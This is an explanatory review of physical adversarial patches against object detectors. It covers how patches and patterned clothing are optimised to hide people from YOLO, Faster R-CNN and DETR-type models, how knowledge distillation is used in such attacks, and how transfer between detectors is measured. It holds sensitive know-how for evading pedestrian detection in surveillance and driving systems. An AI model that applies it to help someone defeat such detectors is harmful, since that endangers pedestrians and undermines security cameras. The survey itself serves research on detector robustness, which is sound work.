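# Knowledge distillation and the transfer of physical adversarial patches between object detectors

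## What are adversarial patches, object detectors and knowledge distillation?

An adversarial patch is a pattern, usually printed, that makes a computer-vision model err wherever it appears in the scene. It covers one region, such as a square of card held in front of the chest, and its maker finds it by numerical optimisation against a trained model. Object detectors are models that locate and name the things in an image. Roadside cameras, drones and driving systems use them to identify pedestrians and vehicles. A patch optimised against one detector often works poorly on others. Researchers have tried to improve this transfer by optimising one patch against several detectors at once, and by knowledge distillation, a training method in which a "teacher" guides a "student".

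### What a detector outputs

A classifier gives one label for a whole image, while a detector gives a list of entries, each with a bounding box (a rectangle, stored as a position, a width and a height), a class such as "person", and a confidence score. Downstream software discards entries whose scores fall below some threshold, so an attack only has to push the score of every box around a person below that threshold to hide them.

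*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first YOLO detector, which divides an image into a 7 × 7 grid of cells. For each cell, the network predicts two boxes and 20 class probabilities, one for each class in the paper's dataset. Each box has five numbers, four for the rectangle and one for the confidence, so the network outputs 30 numbers per cell and 98 boxes per image. Most cells contain no object, and training pushes the confidence of their boxes towards zero. Where there is an object, the confidence should equal the overlap between the predicted box and the true one.

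Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overlap between two boxes as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Boxes that coincide exactly score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0. If two boxes of the same size and shape are offset sideways by half their width, they share half a box and cover one and a half, so their IoU is only one third.

Detectors often predict several boxes for the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates by keeping the box with the highest score, deleting every other box of that class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeating with the next-highest remaining box. Redmon and colleagues report that this adds 2–3% to YOLO's accuracy and that older detectors depend on it more. An attacker who lowers the score of only the best box around a person achieves little, because non-maximum suppression then keeps the next-best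 box instead.

### The main families of detector

Two-stage detectors, of which Faster R-CNN is the standard example, first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify each region. One-stage detectors such as SSD and YOLO skip the proposal step and predict boxes and classes across the whole image in a single pass. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection*, point out that one-stage detectors differ in whether they compute a separate "objectness" score, which estimates whether a location contains any object at all. YOLO releases up to YOLOv7 compute this score and multiply it by the class score. SSD has no such score and instead reserves one class for background. YOLOv8 and later releases have no separate objectness score either. Two detectors that are both called YOLO can therefore differ in the score that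 a patch attack tries to lower.

Transformer-based detectors are the third family. A transformer is a network built on attention, a mechanism that lets each part of the input use information from every other part. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced DETR, a detector that outputs a fixed number of predictions as a set. Training pads the list of true objects with "no object" entries to the same length, finds the one-to-one pairing of predictions and entries with the smallest total mismatch, and computes the loss on those pairs. Each true object is paired with exactly one prediction, so duplicates count as errors and the network learns to avoid them. DETR therefore needs no non-maximum suppression, as *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) explains.

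The families have since become harder to tell apart, so a family label in a results table is best read as a rough guide. YOLOv10 also does without non-maximum suppression, as Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) note in *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study of patches on clothing seen from high-mounted cameras, lists a DETR variant as two-stage in a table but calls it transformer-based in the text.

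Among the 107 papers that Shrestha and colleagues reviewed, YOLO models were by far the most frequent target, and only a few studies tested transformer-based detectors.

### From small perturbations to patches

The older kind of adversarial example changes every pixel a little. Given an image $x$, the attacker looks for an altered image $x'$ that maximizes the probability of a chosen wrong class while changing no pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ ($\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$), so a human viewer sees no difference. But the attacker has to alter the whole image, which *DPatch* (2018), an early patch attack on detectors, describes as hardly feasible against web cameras and autonomous vehicles. Some altered images still work when printed and photographed nearly head-on with a phone, but they tend to fail once the viewpoint and lighting vary.

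Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, instead let the pixels change by any amount, but only inside a small region, and looked for one pattern that would work on any background. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence, and as "toaster" with 99% confidence once their sticker was on the table. They argued that because each training image has a single correct label, the network learns to pick out the most salient item, and that the patch is far more salient than any real object. If so, a toaster patch in front of a detector should add a toaster to its list of detections without changing the other entries.

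Hiding an object therefore requires a different objective. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) optimised a patch to lower the detector's scores for people who carry it. They say they were the first to try this on a class as varied as people. Earlier physical attacks on detectors mostly targeted stop signs, which all look alike.

### The basic patch objective

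In the notation of Shrestha and colleagues, slightly simplified, the patch $\delta^*$ is the solution of

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\ t\sim T}\big[L_{\text{det}}\big(f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)\big],\qquad x_{\text{adv}}=(1-M_t)\odot x+M_t\odot t(\delta).$$

At each step, the attacker takes an image $x$ from a collection $X$, applies a random transformation $t$ (a change of scale, angle or brightness) to the patch $\delta$, and pastes the result into the region marked by the mask $M_t$. The attacker then runs the detector $f$ on the composite image to get the detection score $L_{\text{det}}$, computes how each pixel of the patch would have to change to lower that score, and adjusts the patch slightly in that direction. The detector's parameters stay fixed. For patches meant for print, Thys and colleagues add two penalties, one for colours that a printer cannot reproduce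 and one for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

A patch's effectiveness depends heavily on which score it is trained to minimise. Thys and colleagues attacked YOLOv2 with patches that minimised the class score, the objectness score or the product of the two. At a fixed confidence threshold, 87% of the original detections remained with a patch of random noise, 78% with the class-score patch, 39% with the product patch and 26% with the objectness patch. Lowering the class score tended to change the label from "person" to another class without removing the box.

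If a detector has no objectness score, the attacker has to lower a different score. Bayer and colleagues used the highest objectness score for YOLOv7 and the highest class score for YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and the transformer-based RT-DETR. For YOLOv10, which has two output heads during training, they added the highest scores from both. They took each maximum over all boxes, whereas Huang and colleagues lower the score of only the box that best overlaps the true person.

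Averaging over $t$ is called expectation over transformation, and comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017). They argued that ordinary adversarial images fail in the physical world because the optimiser uses only one view. They instead optimised the average result over a distribution of views. This average cannot be computed exactly, so they estimated it by drawing new random transformations at every optimisation step.

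In simulation, this worked well for flat images. Across 1,000 images, each under 1,000 random transformations, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen class 96.4% of the time on average. It worked less well on physical objects. In 100 photographs of each object, a 3D-printed turtle was classified as a rifle in 82% and a 3D-printed baseball as an espresso in 59%. Making an attack robust to a wider range of transformations also generally requires a larger visible change.

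The objective averages over images and viewing conditions but keeps the detector $f$ fixed, so it does not reward a patch for working on any other detector.

### White-box, black-box and transfer

Computing those pixel changes requires gradients, which in turn require the full model. An attack made with access to the target's parameters and gradients is white-box. In a black-box attack, as *ColorFD* (2026) defines it, the attacker has no access to the target's architecture, parameters or gradients. The attacker can either send the target many trial images and learn from its outputs, or make the patch using full access to another model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) uses a typical threat model of the second kind, in which the attacker has complete knowledge of one person detector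 while making the patch and then tests it on unknown detectors.

A patch's transfer is its effect on a detector that was not used to make it, and a detector kept aside to test this is called held-out. Brown and colleagues used this design with classifiers in 2017, fitting a patch to four models and testing it on a fifth. Fitting one patch to several surrogates at once is called an ensemble attack. A researcher can easily break the held-out condition without noticing, for example by making ten patches and keeping the one that does best on the fifth model.

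A transfer matrix shows the results of using every detector in a collection in turn as surrogate and as target. Bayer and colleagues built one from 280 patches and 28 detectors. There is no agreed layout. Bayer and colleagues put the surrogates along the horizontal axis, whereas Huang and colleagues put them in the rows, so readers have to transpose one matrix to compare the two.

Thys and colleagues used YOLOv2 as their surrogate. They acknowledged that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a candidate target from a different family of detectors, and suggested optimising patches for different architectures at the same time.

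### Measuring what a patch does

The most common metric is mean average precision (mAP), which is based on precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of true objects that are detected. A box is correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box by at least a set IoU, often 0.5, in which case papers write mAP50. Lowering the confidence threshold step by step gives a curve of precision against recall. The area under this curve is the average precision for one class, and mAP is its mean over the classes. A lower mAP under attack means a stronger patch. Some papers instead report how far mAP drops from its value on clean images.

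The starting point of Thys and colleagues is 100% because they used YOLOv2's own detections on the clean images as the "true" boxes. Their percentages therefore measure how far the patch changes YOLOv2's output, which is slightly different from the detector's accuracy against human labels.

The other measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which papers define differently. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation-Enhanced Physical Adversarial Attacks*, count the share of video frames in which the attack succeeds. Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025), in *Teach Me to Trick*, who study classifiers, count the share of altered images that the target mislabels. Huang and colleagues report ASR on YOLOv2 at several IoU thresholds, and their figures show that an ASR is hard to interpret without its threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a plain white patch has an ASR of 16.95% and their optimised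 pattern 89.71%. At 0.9, the white patch reaches 98.86% and the optimised one 99.43%. The stricter threshold probably turns any slightly loose box into a success for the attacker, so the ASR barely distinguishes the two patches.

The white patch in that comparison is a control patch, a plain grey, white or random pattern of the same size as the adversarial patch. It shows how much harm comes from just covering part of the object, which varies between detectors. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a white patch left YOLOv2 with an mAP50 of 65.02 and YOLOv3 with 85.94. An optimised patch that lowered YOLOv2 to 60 would therefore do only about 5 points more harm than the white patch, even though it would look powerful compared with a perfect score.

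Even a plain patch may not be neutral, since all the detectors that Bayer and colleagues tested seemed sensitive to mid-grey. They suspect this is because developers commonly fill the empty margins of training images with that shade. If they are right, a grey control overstates the harm done by simply covering part of an object and makes the optimised patch look weaker than it is, so using several controls is safer than using one.

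### Knowledge distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, aimed to transfer the ability of a large model or a group of models (the teacher) to a small model that takes little compute to run (the student). A trained classifier assigns a probability to every class, and even the probabilities of the wrong classes carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is far larger than the chance of it being mistaken for a carrot. An ordinary label, called the "hard" target, gives only the correct class. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's full set of probabilities, called the "soft" target.

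A confident teacher is a problem here, because its probabilities for the wrong classes are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften them with a temperature $T$. A network produces a raw score $z_i$ for each class, its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Suppose the teacher's logits for three classes are (4, 2, 0). At temperature 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which gives probabilities of about (0.87, 0.12, 0.02). Temperature 2 halves the logits to (2, 1, 0), so the exponentials become 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities are about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). The order is the same, but the probability of the least likely class has risen from under 2% to 9%, enough for the student to learn from it.

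The student trains on a weighted mixture of two losses:

$$L=\alpha\,H\big(y,\,q^{(1)}\big)+(1-\alpha)\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)},\,q^{(T)}\big).$$

Here $H$ is cross-entropy, which measures how badly a prediction fits a target. The left-hand term compares the student's probabilities at temperature 1 with the correct label $y$. The right-hand term compares the student with the teacher, both at temperature $T$. The gradients of the right-hand term shrink in proportion to $1/T^2$, and the factor $T^2$ compensates for this. Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the hard labels.

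The soft term trains a student to rank the wrong classes as the teacher does, which the hard-label loss does not. In an example with three classes, the first class is correct and the teacher's logits are (4, 2, 0). One student has the same logits, and a second has (4, 0, 2), with the two wrong classes swapped. Both give the correct class a probability of 0.87, so the hard-label loss is 0.14 for each. The soft loss at temperature 2, before the factor $T^2$, is 0.83 for the first student and 0.99 for the second.

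On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when trained with soft targets. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still learned enough from the soft targets for other digits to recognise 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after they adjusted a single number, its built-in bias against that class.

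A student can also learn to imitate the teacher's internal activations, which is called feature matching. The training loss is the distance between the two networks' activations at a chosen layer, roughly $\|F_{\text{teacher}}(x)-F_{\text{student}}(x)\|^2$. FitNets is the usual reference. Feature matching suits detectors, which output a long list of boxes and scores rather than a single set of class probabilities, but it requires the two networks' activations to be comparable. Pradhan and colleagues decided against it because their two teachers had different architectures, and used only soft targets.

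### Two different uses of distillation

In research on attacks the word "distillation" covers two procedures that have little in common beyond a teacher and a student. (Defenders use distillation too, to train models that withstand attacks.)

Model distillation stays close to Hinton's method. Pradhan and colleagues train a small classifier to imitate two larger ones of different design, then use the small one as the surrogate. They hope that a student with several teachers will learn more varied boundaries between classes, so that attacks on it also work against models unrelated to the student or its teachers. After distillation is finished, they run an ordinary white-box attack on the student, making small changes to the whole image instead of adding a patch.

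In patch-to-patch distillation no model learns anything. Liu and colleagues start from a patch with no limit on its colours, which is strong but conspicuous. This is the teacher. The student is a second patch, restricted to colours from the surroundings so that it blends in, and weaker for that reason. Both patches go through the same fixed detector, and the student patch receives an extra loss,

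$$L_{\text{distill}}=\sum\big\|(\mathit{feat}_{\text{teacher}}-\mathit{feat}_{\text{student}})\cdot M\big\|_2,$$

where the two $\mathit{feat}$ terms are the detector's internal activations in response to each patch, and $M$ gives weight to the places where the two patches lead to different detection scores. This is feature matching, with pixels in the place of network parameters. The full objective adds this loss, with a weight, to a basic patch loss that lowers the detection scores and worsens the fit of the box.

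The terms are easy to confuse, especially because Liu and colleagues call their teacher patch a "teacher model". The two procedures differ in what the training changes. Model distillation changes the parameters of a surrogate so that attacks carry over to other models. Patch-to-patch distillation changes the colours of a patch, within a single detector, to recover the strength lost to the colour limit. Its objective contains no term for any other detector, so any gain on held-out detectors is a by-product.

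## How well does a patch made for one detector work on another?

How much of its effect a patch loses on a new detector varies widely between pairs of detectors. Some patches harm the new detector about as much as the one they were made for, while others do no more harm than a blank sheet of paper. Most of the evidence is in transfer matrices, which are easy to misread.

### Reading a transfer matrix

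Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) built an early one in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*. They optimised patches on pictures from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes, and pasted the patches digitally onto people. The extract below gives the average precision (AP) for the class "person", in per cent. R50-C4 and R50-FPN are two versions of the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN.

| Patch | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
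|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50-C4 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| R50-FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| Random noise | 53.0 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 70.0 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| No patch | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |

Each of the top four rows is a patch, named after its surrogate, and each column is a target. A lower number means a stronger patch. The cells on the diagonal are white-box results, because the surrogate and the target are the same detector, and the cells off the diagonal measure transfer.

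Comparing scores down a column is fairly safe because the detector and its score without a patch stay the same. It is riskier to compare along a row, since YOLOv2 scores 63.6 without a patch and R50-FPN scores 82.2. If the two scored the same under attack, R50-FPN's score would have fallen further.

The plain patches show how much of the harm comes from optimisation. The YOLOv2 patch lowers R50-FPN from 82.2 to 21.5, a drop of 60.7 points. A plain grey patch lowers it by 32.2 points, so optimisation accounts for the other 28.5. The R50-C4 patch lowers YOLOv3 by 24 points, but a grey patch lowers it by 16, so only 8 points are real transfer.

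Wu and colleagues conclude that YOLO patches transfer well to Faster R-CNN, while Faster R-CNN patches are not very effective against YOLO. The R50-C4 patch does transfer poorly, lowering YOLOv2's score by only 10 points more than a grey patch does, and YOLOv3's by 8. But the R50-FPN patch lowers both scores by about 25 points more than grey, as much as the YOLOv2 patch lowers R50-C4's. Poor transfer therefore seems to be a weakness of the R50-C4 version more than of Faster R-CNN in general.

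The patch made for a detector isn't always the one that lowers its score the most. R50-FPN scores 23.5 under its own patch and 21.5 under the YOLOv2 patch. Patches are evidently harder to optimise on some surrogates than on others, so a patch can be weak because of the surrogate it was made on.

### Transfer within and between families

The most recent matrix comes from Huang and colleagues' study of patterned clothing, published in July 2026. It covers YOLOv2, YOLOv3, a small YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, a later variant of the transformer-based DETR. The results are attack success rates (ASR), so a higher number here means a stronger patch.

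Transfer was strongest within the YOLO family, where the YOLOv5 patch reached 87.05% on YOLOv2. YOLO patches did far worse on Faster R-CNN, at 3.81% to 29.90% depending on the surrogate. Deformable DETR patches transferred better to the YOLO models (74.10% to 74.67%) than YOLO patches did to Deformable DETR (16.19% to 61.90%).

In a separate comparison in the same paper, plain white, grey and noise patterns had ASRs of 5.5% to 6.3% on Faster R-CNN at an IoU threshold of 0.5. If the conditions were similar, the weakest YOLO patch, at 3.81%, was no more effective than those patterns. In the same comparison, the YOLOv2 pattern had an ASR of 79.24% on Faster R-CNN, far above 29.90%, the top of the range in the matrix. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference, so their figures for transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN are uncertain.

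Transfer was also uneven within the YOLO family. When Huang and colleagues tested their YOLOv2 pattern on small versions of newer releases, YOLOv8 still detected 63.81% of the people, YOLOv10 detected 67.05% and YOLOv12 detected 92.38%. With the patch that Thys and colleagues made for YOLOv2 seven years earlier, in 2019, YOLOv12 detected 95.43%, about three points more.

Bayer and colleagues published a much larger matrix in 2024. They made ten patches with each of 28 detectors, using INRIA Person, a small set of photographs of people. They measured how much each patch lowered the mAP of every detector on test images from INRIA Person and COCO. RT-DETR was the only architecture outside the YOLO family.

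Patches from larger models usually transferred better than patches from smaller models of the same family. The larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were the best surrogates and were also the most resistant to patches from other families. Patches from RT-DETR, the two smallest YOLOv8 models and YOLO-NAS (another YOLO variant) transferred worst. The same surrogates did badly on both datasets. Colour doesn't seem to explain the poor transfer, since patches from one of the weak YOLOv8 models had a broadly similar mix of colours to the other patches.

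Size may also explain part of the asymmetry that Huang and colleagues found. Their Deformable DETR needs about 78 billion operations per image, against 5.6 billion for their YOLOv2 and 7.7 billion for their YOLOv5. But their YOLOv3 needs 140 billion, so size can't explain all of the asymmetry.

### The grey patch

Bayer and colleagues also covered people with noise and with various shades of grey. The noise had almost no effect on INRIA Person but lowered mAP much more on COCO, whose scenes are more complex. All the detectors seemed sensitive to mid-grey. Developers use this shade to fill the margins of training images and the gaps in "mosaic" images, which join several pictures into one. A detector could therefore learn to treat mid-grey as a place where there is nothing to find, though Bayer and colleagues offer the link to training only as a hypothesis for later work.

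Other studies give mixed support. In Wu and colleagues' full matrix, grey lowered AP by 4 to 10 points more than random noise did on all eight detectors. But in Huang and colleagues' tests on YOLOv2, grey clothing had an ASR of 13.33%, lower than either noise or white. This result doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the patterns covered most of the body and the metric was different, but it suggests that grey is not especially harmful in every setting.

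### Do transformer-based surrogates make good patches?

The two recent matrices conflict on how well patches made for DETR-type detectors transfer to YOLO models. Huang and colleagues got about 74% on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 with patches from Deformable DETR, whereas Bayer and colleagues, who attacked YOLOv7 to YOLOv10, found RT-DETR among the worst surrogates they tried. No detector appears in both matrices, so both results may be correct.

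The RT-DETR patches also seem to have been weak to begin with. Bayer and colleagues report that patches trained on most other detector families reduced RT-DETR's performance more than its own patches did. If a patch is weak against the detector it was trained on, its failure on other detectors is little evidence about transfer.

The loss could be responsible, since the two studies lowered the scores of different boxes. Bayer and colleagues lowered the highest class score in the whole image, which worked well on YOLOv9 but may work poorly on RT-DETR.

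The area of the pattern also matters, because a larger pattern leaves less of the person visible to any detector, regardless of which surrogate was used to train the pattern. Huang and colleagues covered about 85% of the body. Bayer and colleagues used a square whose side was three quarters of the shorter side of the person's bounding box, which fills only 28% of a box twice as tall as it is wide.

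Finally, the results use different metrics. ASR with a confidence threshold of 0.5 counts a drop in score from 0.9 to 0.4 as a full success, while mAP may hardly change. This could inflate one result relative to the other, but it doesn't explain why RT-DETR did worse than other surrogates on the same metric. Poor optimisation is the most likely explanation, because the results were weak on RT-DETR itself. A fair test would use both transformer-based models with the same loss, pattern size and targets.

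### Printed posters and clothes

Wu and colleagues also printed their patches. They took 630 photographs, some without a poster. The others showed ten different posters at 15 locations, from two distances and with the poster at two heights. They counted an attack as a success if the detector drew no box for the person, and as a partial success if the box covered less than half of the person.

The optimised posters worked better than the plain ones but less well than the same patches in simulation. In simulation, the YOLOv2 patch had cut R50-FPN's AP to 21.5, but R50-FPN was the most robust detector against the posters and lost only a little accuracy. FCOS, which predicts objects without starting from preset boxes, was the most vulnerable, and it had not been the surrogate for any of the patches.

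One of the ten posters was the YOLOv2 patch held upside down. It has the same colours and shapes as the upright patch, yet it performed poorly. Wu and colleagues infer that a busy texture is not enough and that the patch exploits something specific the detector has learned. Their simulations support this, because a crop from a Georges Seurat painting, chosen because it looks like the YOLOv2 patch, did not consistently beat plain grey.

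Wu and colleagues tested the clothing with 360 photographs taken at ten locations. Sweatshirts with patterns made for YOLOv2 hid the wearer from that detector about half the time, but did not transfer well to other detectors. FCOS, which was the easiest detector to fool with posters, was quite robust to the clothes. Wu and colleagues suggest that patterned shirts look more like the clothing in FCOS's training images. A ranking of detectors by vulnerability may therefore hold for only one form of the attack.

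To find out why the patches work less well in print than in simulation, the researchers put small paper patches on printed photographs of people and photographed the result. This removed the folds and movement of real cloth, but the patches worked only slightly better than the posters. The researchers concluded that the camera's image processing, limited resolution and compression cause most of the loss.

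### How transfer results mislead

Results without a control patch can greatly overstate the effect of optimisation. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) compares optimised camouflage patterns made of flat coloured cells with random patterns in the same colours. When the patterns were simply pasted onto people in COCO images, YOLOv10 had an AP of 0.45 under the random patterns and 0.39 to 0.42 under the optimised ones. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reports an AP of 0.59 for the same detector on clean COCO images. Compared with that clean-image figure, the best pattern appears to lower AP by 20 points, but optimisation contributed only about 6 of them.

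The result was very different when the camouflage replaced the clothes of computer-generated people. In one set of colours, AP was 0.70 with the random pattern and 0.26 with the optimised one. The random-pattern control shows that wearing a patterned outfit caused almost none of the drop.

Even a drop measured from a control can be misleading if the detectors start from different levels. The smallest models in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* scored about 20 points lower than larger ones under the random patterns, so they had less accuracy to lose. If a small detector falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and a large one from 0.70 to 0.45, the large one loses more points but only about a third of its accuracy, while the small one loses half.

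In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) report an eight-by-eight matrix in which every mAP is below 45%, and take this as evidence of strong transfer. The matrix includes no plain patch for comparison. They also count each detector's output on clean images as 100% correct, which hides differences in starting accuracy. Most of their mAPs are lower on COCO than on INRIA Person, but Bayer and colleagues saw a difference in the same direction with only noise, so some of the extra drop on COCO may not come from the patch design.

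A more basic problem is that the matrix's labels put the target detectors in the rows, while Yan and colleagues' text puts them on the horizontal axis. For INRIA Person, the column headed YOLOv2 contains eight values between 0.08% and 1.15%. If the labels are right, patches made on YOLOv2 almost completely defeat all eight detectors, which would be remarkable transfer, but if the text is right, YOLOv2 is easily defeated by a patch from any surrogate.

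ASR and mAP are not on a common scale, so an ASR of 74% in one study can't be directly compared with a 30-point fall in mAP in another. For example, a detector might find ten people, each with a confidence of 0.9, and make no false detections. If a patch lowers all ten scores to 0.4, the detector finds nobody at a threshold of 0.5, so the ASR is 100%. But mAP is calculated across all confidence thresholds, and the ten boxes are still correct and still rank above any false detections, so mAP can stay at 100%.

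Both metrics can also count a visible person as hidden. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. A patch may break one good box into several fragments, none of which overlaps the true box enough to count, or the detector may draw a single box around only the upper body. Both count as misses, although a car using the detector would probably still brake. Wu and colleagues had seen the fragmented boxes with their printed clothes, which looked more effective when measured by AP than by success rate because detectors often drew several fragments around the wearer.

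Cao and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the practical attack success rate. A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches the true box, and an image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. Their attack achieves up to 52% on detectors not used to make the patch.

This measure has its own biases in crowded scenes. If each of five people has an independent 10% chance of being hidden, the image counts as a success 41% of the time. But when the detector misses a pedestrian, its box around a neighbour can touch the missed pedestrian's true box, and the attack on that pedestrian then counts as a failure. The measure is useful for judging whether a car might overlook somebody, but it doesn't give the share of people a patch hides.

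The choice of test detectors can make transfer look broader than it is. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* claims transfer "across detector families", but the families are YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and YOLOv12. Bayer and colleagues (2026) likewise tested transfer on 21 detectors from those four releases. An average over such a group is weak evidence of transfer to Faster R-CNN. The YOLOv5 patch by Huang and colleagues would look almost universal if YOLOv2 had been its only target.

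Detectors are also linked, less visibly, by shared training data. Bayer and colleagues call their test "gray box" rather than black-box because the surrogate and all 21 detectors were trained on COCO. Their 2024 paper cites earlier experiments in which attacks transferred better between detectors whose training data overlapped more. Overlap isn't essential, though. Wu and colleagues' COCO patches also lowered AP by large margins on detectors trained on Pascal VOC, a different collection of images.

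## Why does a patch transfer to some detectors and not to others?

An attacker makes a patch by adjusting its pixels in many small steps. Each step lowers the surrogate's detection score by following its gradient, which measures how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Whether the same step also lowers another detector's score depends on that detector's gradient.

### Gradient alignment

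Let $d$ be a small change to the patch and $g_t$ the gradient of the target's detection score. The score then changes by roughly the dot product $d\cdot g_t$: each pixel's change times that pixel's entry in the gradient, summed over the patch. An attacker who has only the surrogate takes a step of size $\varepsilon$ directly against the surrogate's gradient $g_s$, and the target's score changes by

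$$\Delta s_t\approx-\varepsilon\,\frac{g_s\cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|}=-\varepsilon\,\|g_t\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. With full access to the target, the attacker could have lowered the score by $\varepsilon\|g_t\|$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that carries over. If it is 0, the step does nothing to the target, and if it is negative, the step makes the person easier to detect.

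Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived this result for classifiers in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. It separates two quantities that a transfer matrix combines. The length $\|g_t\|$ measures the target's sensitivity to any change in its input, whichever surrogate the attacker used, while the cosine depends on both the surrogate and the target. They tested the result on models that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with different training images for surrogate and target. The better aligned a pair's gradients were, the closer the target's error rate under the transferred attack came to its error rate under a white-box attack. Tests on malware classifiers gave similar results.

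Nobody can compute the cosine for a true black-box target, because that requires the target's gradient, so the formula explains transfer after the fact but is little help in predicting it. For patches, the cosine should include only the pixels inside the patch, since the attacker can't change the others. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) raises a related objection, that the plain cosine treats every pixel as an active contributor even though classifiers trained to withstand attacks effectively ignore many of them.

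### Where the approximation fails

The formula holds for small changes. Demontis and colleagues note that it can also hold for larger ones if the model's response is close to linear, but their derivation leaves out the limits on pixel values. A patch can change pixels by any amount within those limits, but once a pixel is fully black or white, it can't go any further, whatever the gradient.

Adding up the steps partly fixes the account. If each step is small, the total change in the target's score is the sum of the dot products from each step, so the gradients of the surrogate and target have to stay aligned throughout the optimisation. In classifiers they tend not to. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) reports that the two gradients can increasingly diverge after the first few steps. The later steps would then improve the attack on the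 surrogate but add little on the target.

Saturation is another problem. *S$^4$ST* (2024) describes how, when an attack pushes a classifier towards a chosen class, the surrogate's confidence in that class quickly approaches 1, after which the gradient vanishes and the attack overfits. A patch that hides people should run into the same problem as the surrogate's score approaches 0. Many detectors produce their scores with a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and has slope $p(1-p)$ at score $p$. The slope is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but about 0.01 at a score of 0.01, so the surrogate's gradient becomes about 25 times weaker, even if another detector still gives the person a score of 0.7.

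So a cosine measured on clean images, as Demontis and colleagues measured it, may say little about a finished patch.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

A patch can also exploit a dip in the surrogate's score that other models don't have. Demontis and colleagues measured this as the variance of the surrogate's loss when they retrained it on fresh samples of the same kind of data. If the dips move with each retraining, an attack that relies on one may fail even on a retrained copy of the surrogate. Strongly regularised surrogates, which are trained with a penalty that keeps the model's response smooth, varied less and gave better transfer on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate training data.

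*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) also links a flatter loss to better transfer. Bringing a surrogate's behaviour closer to another model's flattened the surrogate's loss, and attacks made on it transferred better. But *RobustBlack* (2024) lists flatness among half a dozen proposed causes of transfer and notes that results on it conflict.

I don't think this conflicts, at least not yet, with the finding by Bayer and colleagues that larger YOLO models make better surrogates than smaller ones.

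Demontis and colleagues compared two neural networks that had the same number of neurons and differed only in regularisation, so their experiment doesn't test the effect of network size.

### Necks, heads and features

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides a detector into three parts. The backbone turns the image into feature maps, the neck combines these maps, and the head turns them into boxes and scores. Many detectors share a backbone such as ResNet, while necks and heads vary a lot. An attack on the final scores works through the surrogate's neck and head, so it may come to depend on parts that the target doesn't have.

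Detectors also differ in box assignment, the rule that decides which predictions are trained to detect each object. The original YOLO assigns an object to the grid cell that contains its centre, whereas DETR pairs each object with the prediction that gives the best overall fit. A patch that suppresses the predictions assigned to a person under one rule may not suppress those assigned under the other. In *Improving Transferability of Physical Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors Through Multi-Model Optimization*, Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2024) attribute model-specific attacks to differences in architecture, training data and detection strategy. Detectors usually differ in several of these ways at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

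Even the best choice of score doesn't generalise. Thys and colleagues hid people from YOLOv2 best by lowering objectness alone. In *Patch of Invisibility*, Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023) got better results by lowering the product of objectness and class score than by lowering objectness alone. They searched without gradients among natural-looking images from a generator, so the search method may explain some of the difference.

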